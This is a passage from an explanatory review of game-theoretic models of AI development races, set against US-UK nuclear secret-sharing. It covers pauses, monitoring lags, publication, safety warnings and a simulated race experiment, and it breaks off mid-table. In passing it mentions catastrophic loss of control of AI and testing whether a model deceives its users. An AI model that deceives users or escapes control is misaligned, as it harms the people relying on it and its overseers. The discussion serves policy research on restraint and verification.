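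In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which stopped the government from sharing nuclear weapons secrets with any other country. Roosevelt and Churchill had kept their agreement secret, so most members of Congress did not know that they were breaking a promise to Britain. The cut-off therefore did not result simply from a unified state calculating its relative gains. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957.

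Congress changed the law in 1958, and in July Britain and the United States signed an agreement that allowed them to exchange weapon designs. Britain soon began to build warheads based on an American design. From 1960 to 1979 Britain also sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium and received in return about 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and a few kilograms of tritium.

### What made the exchanges possible

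How close research was to military use mattered most between enemies. The United States and the Soviet Union shared work on magnetic fusion but never warhead designs, as Powell's argument would predict. Allies could share weapon designs because neither expected the other to attack. Both also feared the Soviet Union, so in Snidal's terms an exchange improved each ally's position against its main rival. Even these allies shared the less dangerous research first. According to the 1958 press report *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies*, they had exchanged information on fusion since 1956, two years before they resumed exchanging weapon designs.

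But the United States withheld its secrets from Britain for 12 years even though it did not fear a British attack. A harmless partner can still leak secrets to a dangerous one, as happened through Fuchs. The United States also worried about Britain's nuclear industry, which shows that states may compete over profits even while they fight a war together. This supports Grieco's view that friendship does not remove concern for relative gains.

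Sharing nuclear weapons research seems to have depended more on equal contributions than sharing fusion research did. American officials restricted the weapons exchange when Britain had fallen far behind, and Congress restored it after Britain had shown that it could build a hydrogen bomb alone. By then secrecy no longer kept Britain from having the weapon, and Britain had designs and plutonium to offer. The timing does not prove that Britain's progress was the reason, because the Soviet Union had also launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and the launch frightened Americans into wanting closer scientific cooperation with their allies. Fusion researchers were closer to equal when they began, and none of them had a finished product that the others lacked.

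An independent check convinced physicists who had good reason to doubt fusion results. Perón's false claim had helped start two national programmes, and physicists around the world had taken ZETA's false temperature seriously. Yet many of them refused to believe the true figures from T-3 until the British team measured them. A country can easily allow such a check when it reveals nothing the country needs to hide. The Soviet Union could let foreigners open T-3 because it was willing to share the whole machine. Britain proved that it could build a hydrogen bomb by exploding one, since other countries could detect the explosion without seeing the design.

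## Shared danger as a reason to slow down

Unlike with sharing, rivals gain little from slowing down unless speed threatens them with a loss. Most models of restraint in AI therefore assume that any competitor's progress raises the risk of a disaster that would harm them all.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the disaster leaves every team with nothing. If it works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, and it corresponds to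 the winner's margin.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety a little wins some races it would have lost, but it also makes disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway. With n teams, these effects balance when each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en). If that exceeds 1, each team chooses full safety. When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose 0.5 and cause a disaster half the time, while five teams each choose 0.2 and cause one 80 percent of the time. If e falls to 0.5 with μ still 1, two teams choose full safety.

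When the teams choose less than full safety, they would all be better off if they all chose more. But each team chooses only once, so none can make its caution depend on what the others do.

### A race against a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that watch each other and can change their speed at any time, anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's profit grows at a proportional rate α with its own progress and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's readiness, advances at a fixed speed g below 1.

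There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it moves above, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster arrives, may rise as the gap between the firm's capability and the threshold widens. It continues during a pause until the threshold catches up, because it depends on that gap and not on how fast the firms are advancing.

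Suppose both firms start at the threshold. If they race, each firm's profit grows at α − β. If they pace, advancing together at speed g, it grows at g(α − β). Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to each firm's profit growth but exposes both to the hazard. Since the hazard can change during a race, the model uses an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same to the firms. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), each firm does better by racing than by pacing, whatever its rival does.

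A leader that slows to speed g while its rival keeps racing loses (1 − g)α of growth. This is more than it would lose if both slowed, because the rival's progress hurts it as much as before. It also avoids the hazard only until the rival catches up. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α. This cutoff is higher than the one for slowing together by (1 − g)β, the amount a firm gains when its rival slows down too.

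With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing by both firms whatever happens |

More danger therefore makes restraint easier, but a hazard too low to make the firms slow down can still be very high for everyone else. At a constant hazard of 0.4, a race has an 86 percent chance of ending in disaster within five units of time. Both firms would choose to race anyway, because they count only their own profits and value early profits more than late ones.

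Faster safety progress also favours pacing, because it reduces the growth that firms give up by following the threshold. If g were 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Patience also favours pacing if the hazard rises during a race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous stages.

### When expectations decide

Between the two cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing together to racing together, but they may still race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. The leader is exactly on the safety threshold, with a capability of 0.20, and the follower is at 0.10. The leader can race at once or advance at the speed of safety until the follower catches up. The table shows the value of each course to the leader, as a multiple of its initial rate of profit. The last row follows from the same formulas.

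| Leader's choice | After the follower catches up | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Race at once | It never does | 0.3448 |
| Slow down | Both race | 0.3396 |
| Slow down | Both pace | 0.3699 |

If the leader expects the follower to keep racing after catching up, it races too, because by slowing down it would gain only a short period of safety and lose the lead. If it expects the follower to pace after catching up, it slows down. Both kinds of follower race while they are behind, so the leader cannot tell from a follower's speed whether it will pace later. As in the stag hunt, both firms could want the cooperative result and still fail to reach it because neither trusts the other.

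The threat to race again can sustain pacing in this range. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, racing is the best response to a rival that races, so the threat is credible. Firms can then keep pacing permanently from the threshold if and only if each prefers this to a race. Each firm sees the other's progress at once and can respond, so cheating doesn't bring the large one-off gain that made exchange over many projects fragile. If firms saw each other's progress only after a delay, a cheater would have time to build a lead.

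Firms that are already far above the threshold may not wait for safety to catch up. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 at any distance above the threshold and the other numbers are unchanged. Two evenly matched firms will then pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time, a period in which racing would raise their profits by 13 percent. Firms can therefore agree to pace themselves more easily before they outrun safety than afterwards.

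### Stopping for good

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and models two firms that cannot resume once they stop. In the model, danger comes only from advancing, so it ends when both firms have stopped.

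Suppose the hazard rises as the technology advances, and α has the same meaning as before. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop when the hazard reaches α. A firm left to advance alone would stop there, because further progress would no longer be worth the danger. Its rival knows this and can safely stop first. Neither firm has to promise to stop, and expectations alone cannot keep them racing forever, as they could in the middle region of the other model.

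But competing firms stop too late. If two firms could commit to stopping together, they would stop when the hazard reached α − β. With α at 2 and β at 1, they would stop at a hazard of 1, while competing firms continue until it reaches 2. If the hazard doubles in one unit of time, competing firms continue for one unit longer, with a 76 percent chance of disaster during that time.

These are the cutoffs from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* with g set to 0, and the models differ on what happens between them. A firm that has only paused can threaten to resume if its rival cheats, which can sustain restraint at a hazard below α. A firm that has stopped permanently can't make this threat, so rivals that can see each other may find it easier to agree on a reversible pause than on a permanent ban.

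The result also requires each firm to believe that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh consider a rival that might never stop, however great the danger. In one example, news that a firm has stopped takes two units of time on average to reach the other. If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is rational, they race until disaster strikes. Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may either stop at once or race forever. As the perceived chance rises above 17 percent, the probability that two rational firms race forever quickly approaches zero. These thresholds are low because, in the example, a firm values a world where both have stopped 8.5 times as much as an endless race. If that ratio were smaller, each firm would need more confidence that its rival is rational.

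### The prize and the risk to others

Gan estimates how much of a race between three AI companies comes from competition for market leadership, and how much comes from each company ignoring risk that would fall on the others. In Gan's model, each company chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. The model covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower progress gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also means more months at each level.

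When the companies race, they use half their computing power for capability research, the takeoff takes 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would cut the research share almost to zero. The takeoff would then take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be about 6 percent, or 4.1 percent if the companies also raised the share of computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent.

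Gan adds up the hazard over the whole takeoff and asks how much another month of delay must reduce this total for a company to accept the delay. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025, the monthly discount rate, is enough. A racing company requires about 0.083, 33 times as much. Impatience accounts for 0.0025 of this. Another 0.005 arises because each company counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and the remaining 0.075 because arriving earlier improves its odds of winning the prize.

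The two causes reinforce each other, as the model's results without one or both of them show.

| What drives the companies | Research share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The contest and the ignored risk | 50% | 75% |
| The ignored risk only | 0.33% | 12% |
| The contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between 75 and 6 percent. Removing the ignored risk first leaves only 39 percent of the gap attributable to the contest. The contest's average share is 65 percent, but neither cause alone would produce anything close to the full race.

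Gan takes this scenario's 18 months, 75 percent risk and number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and then makes the contest strong enough to explain that choice. The calculation therefore does not show that real companies compete this hard. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. If the risk is below about 12 percent, impatience and the ignored risk explain the assumed speed without any contest. Companies could therefore race fast because they badly want to win or because they think the danger is small.

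The 69-month delay may also be longer than any group of companies would accept. If a common rule could add no more than 12 months, it could not reduce the probability of catastrophe below 47 percent.

### Can one company slow the others?

In Gan's model, a company that adopts the common rule alone achieves only 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if all three followed it. The other two reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. A voluntary pledge by all three would not last, because each could gain by speeding up again.

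The apparent contradiction with *Cooperating against Catastrophe* arises because Gan's companies choose one research share for the whole takeoff and therefore cannot punish a rival that breaks its pledge. Real companies can change their plans within months, which makes the other model more realistic on this point. But they cannot always see what rivals are doing internally, so the immediate response that sustains pacing in that model is also unrealistic.

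*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. According to UChicago Harris (2026), if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In Gan's model, by contrast, the response depends on the size of the prize. With three equal companies, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

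Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if the number of firms is above a critical level, firms may race even when building AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that stays out would still suffer from a catastrophe that another firm caused, so it may as well try to win.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this reasoning, arguing that a shared catastrophe, however large, does not deter a race. In an invented example, the first of two rivals to deploy a system wins 12 and the other gets nothing, if there is no disaster. Whoever goes first, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster in which each loses L. If one rival expects the other to deploy, its expected payoff is 0.7 × 12 − 0.3L from going first and −0.3L from waiting. Going first is therefore better by 8.4, whatever the value of L.

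The disaster cancels out because waiting does nothing to prevent it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down does reduce the danger, at least until its rival catches up, and its rival may then slow down too. Whether a competitor slows down out of fear therefore depends on both how bad the disaster would be and whether slowing down would make it less likely.

In Gan's model, requiring more safety work without limiting speed reduces the risk of catastrophe less than a common rule does. If every company had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, all three would race faster, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of development.

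A company may also wait for reasons unrelated to mutual restraint. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may delay a new system to learn from the experience of a rival that goes first. Such a firm wants its rival to go ahead, so its delay doesn't show that it would support a pause.

### When the leader pauses and the follower races

Roussel and colleagues study two states that must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A state that pauses loses speed but can still win. If it wins, its system is safe, while a state that races and wins causes a disaster 15 percent of the time. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, whose estimates vary widely.

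Four quantities determine the outcome: the capability gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control (C) relative to the value of a safe win, and technological uncertainty. Uncertainty limits how much a lead or a cut in safety improves a state's chance of winning.

Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a disaster −C. The table applies the model's formulas to two pairs of states when uncertainty is low. The states in the first pair are level, while in the second the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice.

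| Cost of losing control (C) | Level states | One state ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 1.6 to 3.6 | Both race, or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 3.6 to 8.9 | Both race, or both pause | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues use the name Preemption for a situation where both states race, and Safe Harmony for one where both pause. In Trust, either result is stable, because each state will pause only if it expects the other to pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races.

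In Subversion, if C is 2 and the follower races, the leader does better by pausing than by racing. Pausing reduces the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 62 percent, but it also reduces the chance of disaster from 15 to about 6 percent, so the leader's expected payoff is 0.51 instead of 0.45. By racing while the leader pauses, the follower raises its own chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent and its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21. The leader pauses out of self-interest, but this is not cooperation, because the follower gives nothing in return.

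A smaller winner's advantage makes a joint pause easier. If a safe loss were worth 0.3 instead of 0, level states could both pause once C reached 0.8, and would always pause above 5.9. *Against racing to AGI* argues that states may overestimate the benefits of winning and so race when it is not in their interest. More uncertainty also helps, because cutting safety then adds less to a state's chance of winning. In the original example with level states, doubling the uncertainty lowers the two cutoffs from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2.

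Roussel and colleagues believe governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They point to open letters by AI researchers, opinion polls, and a declaration signed by 28 countries at a 2023 summit in Britain. This evidence shows that people are worried, but governments will pause only if they fear disaster enough compared with defeat by a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

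### Unequal fears and unequal losses

In all these models, restraint is less likely if the rivals disagree about the danger. In the example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, suppose one firm believes the effective hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.4. Starting level on the threshold, the second firm expects 0.417 from racing and 0.4 from pacing, so it races. The first firm would prefer that both pace, but it also races, because it would only lose its position by slowing down while its rival races.

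The less worried firm therefore decides for both. If the first firm believed the hazard was above 1, it might slow down alone, but only while it was ahead. In this model, a firm's caution no longer affects the hazard once a reckless rival has taken the lead. Evidence of danger can therefore encourage restraint most when it convinces the most optimistic competitor, and it may change nothing if it only adds to the alarm of those already worried.

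The models also assume that disaster would hit everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues give every team a payoff of 0 after a disaster, however careful it was. In the race model of *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, only a developer that ignores safety procedures bears the risk.

Private risk can make each competitor safer without giving them any reason to cooperate. A developer that would bear all the harm from its own accident has more reason to be careful. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 33 percent if each company fully accounts for the hazard it adds. But if an accident would ruin only the developer that caused it, rivals might benefit from it and would have no reason to slow down to prevent it.

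Even when a disaster hits everyone, how much each competitor loses depends on what it has at stake. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms lose their future profits if disaster strikes, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to society. A firm that expects to go bankrupt soon has little future profit to protect, so it has less reason to hold back than a rival that expects to lead the industry for decades.

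### More than two or three competitors

Additional competitors usually make a race more dangerous. In Gan's model, two companies spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three companies, it is 75 percent, and with four or five it is 81 percent. Each new company is another rival the others could take the prize from, and each company then takes a smaller share of the risk into account. These figures assume that, for a given share of computing power spent on capability research, the total hazard is the same for any number of companies. If each company instead adds its own fixed amount of hazard, the total risk still rises as the number of companies grows from one to five.

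Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that dividing the same total resources among more firms leads the firms to put less into safety and more into speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but according to UChicago Harris, it can also make AGI safer when there are few competitors, because the firms spend some of the extra money on safety. So the researchers don't conclude that governments should always restrict what AI companies can spend.

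In *Racing to Ruin*, adding firms does not change the point by which all of them stop, as long as each firm sees every other firm's decision immediately and knows that all of them are rational. The first firm to stop knows that the others will notice, the second knows the same about the remaining firms, and so on until the last firm, which prefers to stop once it is alone. With ten firms, this reasoning has to hold for all ten, and a single firm that never stops would be enough to keep the danger growing.

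## What secrecy, publication and warnings do

Rivals that can see each other's progress can hold back together, because each can respond if the other speeds up. But some kinds of information make a race faster or more dangerous. Capability knowledge, such as a better training method, makes the company that receives it a stronger competitor. Safety knowledge, such as a way to test whether a model is deceiving its users, makes AI systems less dangerous. A company can use news of a rival's progress to judge how close the race is and whether the rival is keeping to an agreed pace, even though the news reveals no methods. Evidence of a danger can lead others to take precautions, but it may also suggest that whoever found it has built a powerful system.

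Safety knowledge seems the easiest to share, but companies may use some of the extra safety to go faster. In Gan's model of three competing companies, if safety research produced 25 percent more knowledge for the same effort and the companies kept their speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models races between states, finds that this response can even reverse the gain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can respond to each other, faster safety progress instead favours pacing.

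Sharing knowledge about capabilities can sometimes persuade a rival to show restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without an enforcer. But if being ahead is very valuable, whether rivals can avoid a race depends on how far apart they are.

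### Progress that stays hidden

In the basic pacing model, firms see each other's progress immediately, but in practice an AI company's best internal model may be well ahead of anything it has released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore adds a fixed monitoring lag (L), the time it takes for a firm's progress to become visible to its rival. A firm deploys each new AI model only after this lag, and until then the model earns nothing and creates no danger.

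A firm that secretly races while its rival paces can go unnoticed for L units of time. The cheater moves at speed 1 while the rival moves at g, the speed of safety progress, so the cheater builds a lead of L(1 − g). Once the rival notices, it races too, but it cannot close the gap because both firms now move at full speed. The cheater keeps higher profits until disaster strikes.

In the earlier example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, pacing is worth 0.4 to each firm. If the hazard is a constant h whenever the leading firm is above the safety threshold, cheating is worth

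1/(1.5 + h) − e^(−(1.5 + h)L) × [1/(1.5 + h) − 1/(2 + h)]

With no lag, cheating is worth the same as an open race, 1/(2 + h). As the lag grows, the value of cheating rises towards 1/(1.5 + h), the value of racing against a rival that never notices. Firms can keep pacing only if the lag does not exceed the critical lag, at which cheating is worth exactly 0.4.

| Hazard | Critical lag | Extra profit a cheater keeps at that lag, compared with an even race |
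|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 36% |

Below a hazard of 0.5, firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag. At 1 or above, they can sustain it at every lag, because each firm prefers to stay at the safety threshold whatever its rival does. Monitoring therefore matters most between 0.5 and 1, where the threat of a race keeps both firms pacing.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal work. Each firm could gain from committing to this, because it would make the firm's own promise to hold back more believable. METR has also studied the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. If such agents are dangerous, a long lag hides that danger as well as the cheating, so the case for outside evaluation may be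 stronger than the model implies.

Fudenberg and Koh show, in a model where stopping is permanent, that faster news can also undermine restraint when firms barely trust each other. Suppose each firm thinks its rival has about an 8 percent chance of being rational and otherwise will never stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, two rational firms may both stop at once. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3, they race until disaster, because each loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. A firm gains by stopping first only if news takes less than 0.56.

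### A pause that leaves less time to respond

The time available to detect cheating can shrink during an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind that pause AI development together. Both keep adding computing power during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes research moves faster the later it starts. If the follower cheated at the beginning, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

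Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every cheat. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if both race. A country gets 3.2 if it cheats successfully, but only 1 if its rival finds out in time and resumes development. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent, even though about two in three attempts would still succeed at that rate.

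As the time to respond shrinks, keeping the chance of detection at 32 percent requires more monitoring. Each country will pay at most 1.5 for it, which is what it gains from a joint pause compared with a race. With Gan's assumed costs, monitoring becomes too expensive about 19 months into the pause, when the follower needs less than 6.9 months to catch up. Halving the costs would delay that point to about 32 months. No evidence supports these payoffs, so the dates are only illustrations. But any long pause during which computing power keeps growing would face the same problem.

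### When knowing a rival's position adds danger

Armstrong and colleagues (2013 report, 2016 journal article) found that a race in their model is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. This finding seems to favour secrecy. The larger the maximum capability (μ), the less cutting safety affects the result, and e is again the winner's margin. Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster for two teams.

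| μ | e | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When each team knows both teams' capabilities, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. If it leads by d, it chooses a safety level of d/e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 and causes a disaster nine times out of ten. If the teams did not know they were so close, they would have to consider every possible gap and would take more care.

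A team that knows only its own capability takes the greatest risks when it is weak. Telling it how capable its rival is can make the race safer if the winner's margin is small, as the last row shows. With e at 0.5, a team that knows it leads by 0.5 or more chooses full safety.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also find that revealing capabilities has opposing effects. States compete less if they discover that they are far apart in capability, but those that discover they are close face the problem in Armstrong's model, where a small lead leaves little room for precautions.

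The disagreement with *Cooperating against Catastrophe* comes from differences in what competitors learn and how they can respond. Armstrong's teams learn about capabilities they cannot change, then choose once, so no team can respond to another's caution or recklessness. In the pacing model, firms learn how fast their rival has been moving and can adjust their own speed. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach.

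An outside evaluator who reported a company's progress would reveal its position and its recent speed. This should help rivals that are already trying to hold back together. Rivals that aren't may learn only that the race is close.

### If every laboratory published at once

In Gan's model of a race between three companies, all three would slow to the pace of the best common rule if they each published every capability finding immediately.

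In the ordinary race, a company hurries partly to improve its odds of the prize and partly because it counts only a third of the hazard it adds. Publication removes the first reason, because any research one company does moves all three companies forward together and leaves each with a one-in-three chance of the prize.

It also removes the second. Each company now does a third of the shared research. If one company works harder, it brings the common finish forward by a third as much as if all three had done so, and it adds a third as much hazard. Because the benefit and the danger shrink in the same proportion, the company weighs them as it would under a common rule. In this sense, it bears the full risk that its work adds. With Gan's numbers, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 6 percent, as it does under the common rule.

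In the worked example of a single race, sharing made both laboratories faster, but they could not choose how hard to work and faced no disaster. Gan also assumes that shared progress depends on the companies' average research, so combining their findings does not itself speed them up. If the findings added up instead, each company could do even less research and reach the same slow pace. But companies that ignored the danger would have little reason to cut back, so publication would make their race faster.

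Delaying publication restores some of the competition. In Gan's formula, each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08. If companies published everything six months late, one of them could get six months ahead of two evenly matched rivals, which would raise its chance of winning the prize from 33 to 44 percent.

Private research also gives companies a reason to hurry, and each company has a reason to keep some of its research private. A company that reads its rivals' findings while withholding its own gains the same advantage as a laboratory that cheats on an exchange, and its rivals may not notice. Inspectors who checked only how much computing power each company used for safety would not solve this problem, because the findings would stay private.

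Foreign rivals may be the hardest problem, and Gan's open-source calculation leaves them out. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a follower country that initially gets 81 percent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. In the simplest version of the model, where the follower's own research advances at a constant speed, doubling the rate at which knowledge spreads would cut the time it needs to catch a paused leader from 12 months to about 8. Immediate publication could spread knowledge faster still. A foreign programme that read everything and published nothing would also keep both of its reasons to race. Domestic companies could share their findings only with one another, but they would then have to keep information known to several companies from leaking abroad.

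### Warnings that hint at a lead

A laboratory can reveal something about its progress without publishing its methods. Haotian Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* considers a laboratory with verified evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability. A public warning lets others protect themselves, for example by repairing vulnerable software. But the warning also suggests that the laboratory is ahead, because advanced laboratories are more likely to find such dangers. A rival may then start its next training run sooner.

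The outcome depends on five quantities:

- q is the probability that a laboratory with such evidence is advanced, meaning that it has reached a technical milestone but its rival could still profitably catch up.
- u is how likely the rival must think this is before speeding up becomes worthwhile, given that the danger is now confirmed.
- K_H is what an advanced laboratory loses if its rival speeds up.
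- K_L is what a less advanced laboratory loses. It is smaller than K_H because that laboratory has less of a lead to protect.
- b is what the sender gains by warning, including a lower risk of an accident and any outside reward.

Preparing a warning also takes work, and the amount varies from case to case. For instance, the laboratory may have to get its evidence checked or remove details that criminals could use.

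Suppose q is 0.6, u is 0.5, K_H is 2, K_L is 1 and b is 1. If the rival never reacted to warnings, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often. The rival would then think there was a 60 percent chance that a sender was advanced, which is more than the 50 percent it needs, so it would speed up. But if it always sped up, an advanced laboratory would gain 1 and lose 2 by warning, so it would stay silent. A warning would then show that the sender was not advanced, so the rival would have no reason to speed up.

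The stable result lies between these extremes. The rival speeds up after a fraction b/b† of warnings, where b† is the benefit at which it would always do so:

b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u) = 2 + 0.2/0.1 = 4

With b at 1, the rival speeds up after 25 percent of warnings. An advanced laboratory therefore expects to lose 0.5 by warning, and warns only if its preparation cost is below 0.5. A less advanced laboratory expects to lose 0.25, and warns only if its preparation cost is below 0.75. Advanced laboratories therefore warn less often. They make up 60 percent of the laboratories with evidence but send only half of the warnings, so the rival puts the probability that a sender is ahead at 0.5.

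If a government reward raises b to 2, both cost limits and the number of warnings double. The rival now speeds up after 50 percent of warnings, so it speeds up four times as often overall, although its belief about each sender stays at 0.5. Someone who examined only the published warnings would find the same mix of senders as before and could miss the faster race.

Compulsory publication would provoke a stronger response in this example. The rival would know that advanced laboratories could no longer stay silent, so its belief would rise to 0.6 and it would speed up every time. A real warning may also reveal progress directly. Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Claude Mythos Preview, for example, included test results. Ding's model excludes such results to isolate what a rival can infer from the warning alone.

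If a laboratory's only reward for warning a rival is a lower risk of a shared accident, it will not send a warning that it expects to increase that risk. Its voluntary warnings therefore make an accident less likely, even after accounting for the rival's response. An outside reward can lead it to send warnings that increase the risk. Suppose that precautions taken after a warning reduce the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that speeds up raises it by 4. Warnings then increase the risk overall if the rival speeds up after more than 75 percent of them, which happens in this example when b is above 3. The risk is lowest when b is 1.5, so a reward that raised b from 1.5 to 2 would increase both the number of warnings and the risk of an accident.

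When b is no greater than K_L, another outcome is possible in which no laboratory warns, because each expects its rival to treat any warning as proof of a lead. Ding considers this outcome fragile, since less advanced laboratories have the most to gain by warning.

A confidential channel lets laboratories warn defenders without telling their rival. Suppose b is 2 for a public warning and 1.8 for a confidential report, which reaches fewer defenders. An advanced laboratory will warn publicly only if its expected loss from the rival's response is at most 0.2. Since K_H is 2, the rival can speed up after at most 10 percent of public warnings, compared with 50 percent before. About 30 percent of the advanced laboratories that report do so confidentially, while less advanced laboratories continue to warn publicly. Both kinds report more often than before, and the rival's belief after a public warning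 is still 0.5.

The confidential channel also makes rewards safer. If a government pays the same amount for public and confidential reports, the difference between them remains 0.2. A larger reward therefore brings in more reports without making the rival more likely to respond to each public warning. This works only if the confidential reports reach enough of the people who can act on them and don't leak.

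## How people and language models behave in simulated AI races

In the models of restraint, competitors work out their best course and follow it. People and language models may not behave this way, so researchers have put both into the same simulated race.

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han designed a race game for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired strangers recruited online, and each player ran a company competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, which makes nine rounds on average.

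The company that went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner that had played Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent risk. The loser faced no risk and kept its income from the rounds.

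That income was small. In each round the two companies divided 4 points in proportion to the steps they had taken that round, and a company that played Safe lost 1 point. As given earlier, each company therefore earned 1 point if both played Safe and 2 if both played Unsafe. If only one played Unsafe, it earned 2.4 and its rival earned 0.6. Playing Unsafe thus earned more in any single round, whatever the rival did, and also brought the prize closer. Its only downside came at the end of the race, and only for a winner.

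That cost can outweigh everything else. The table shows what players who never change their choice can expect from an average race.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
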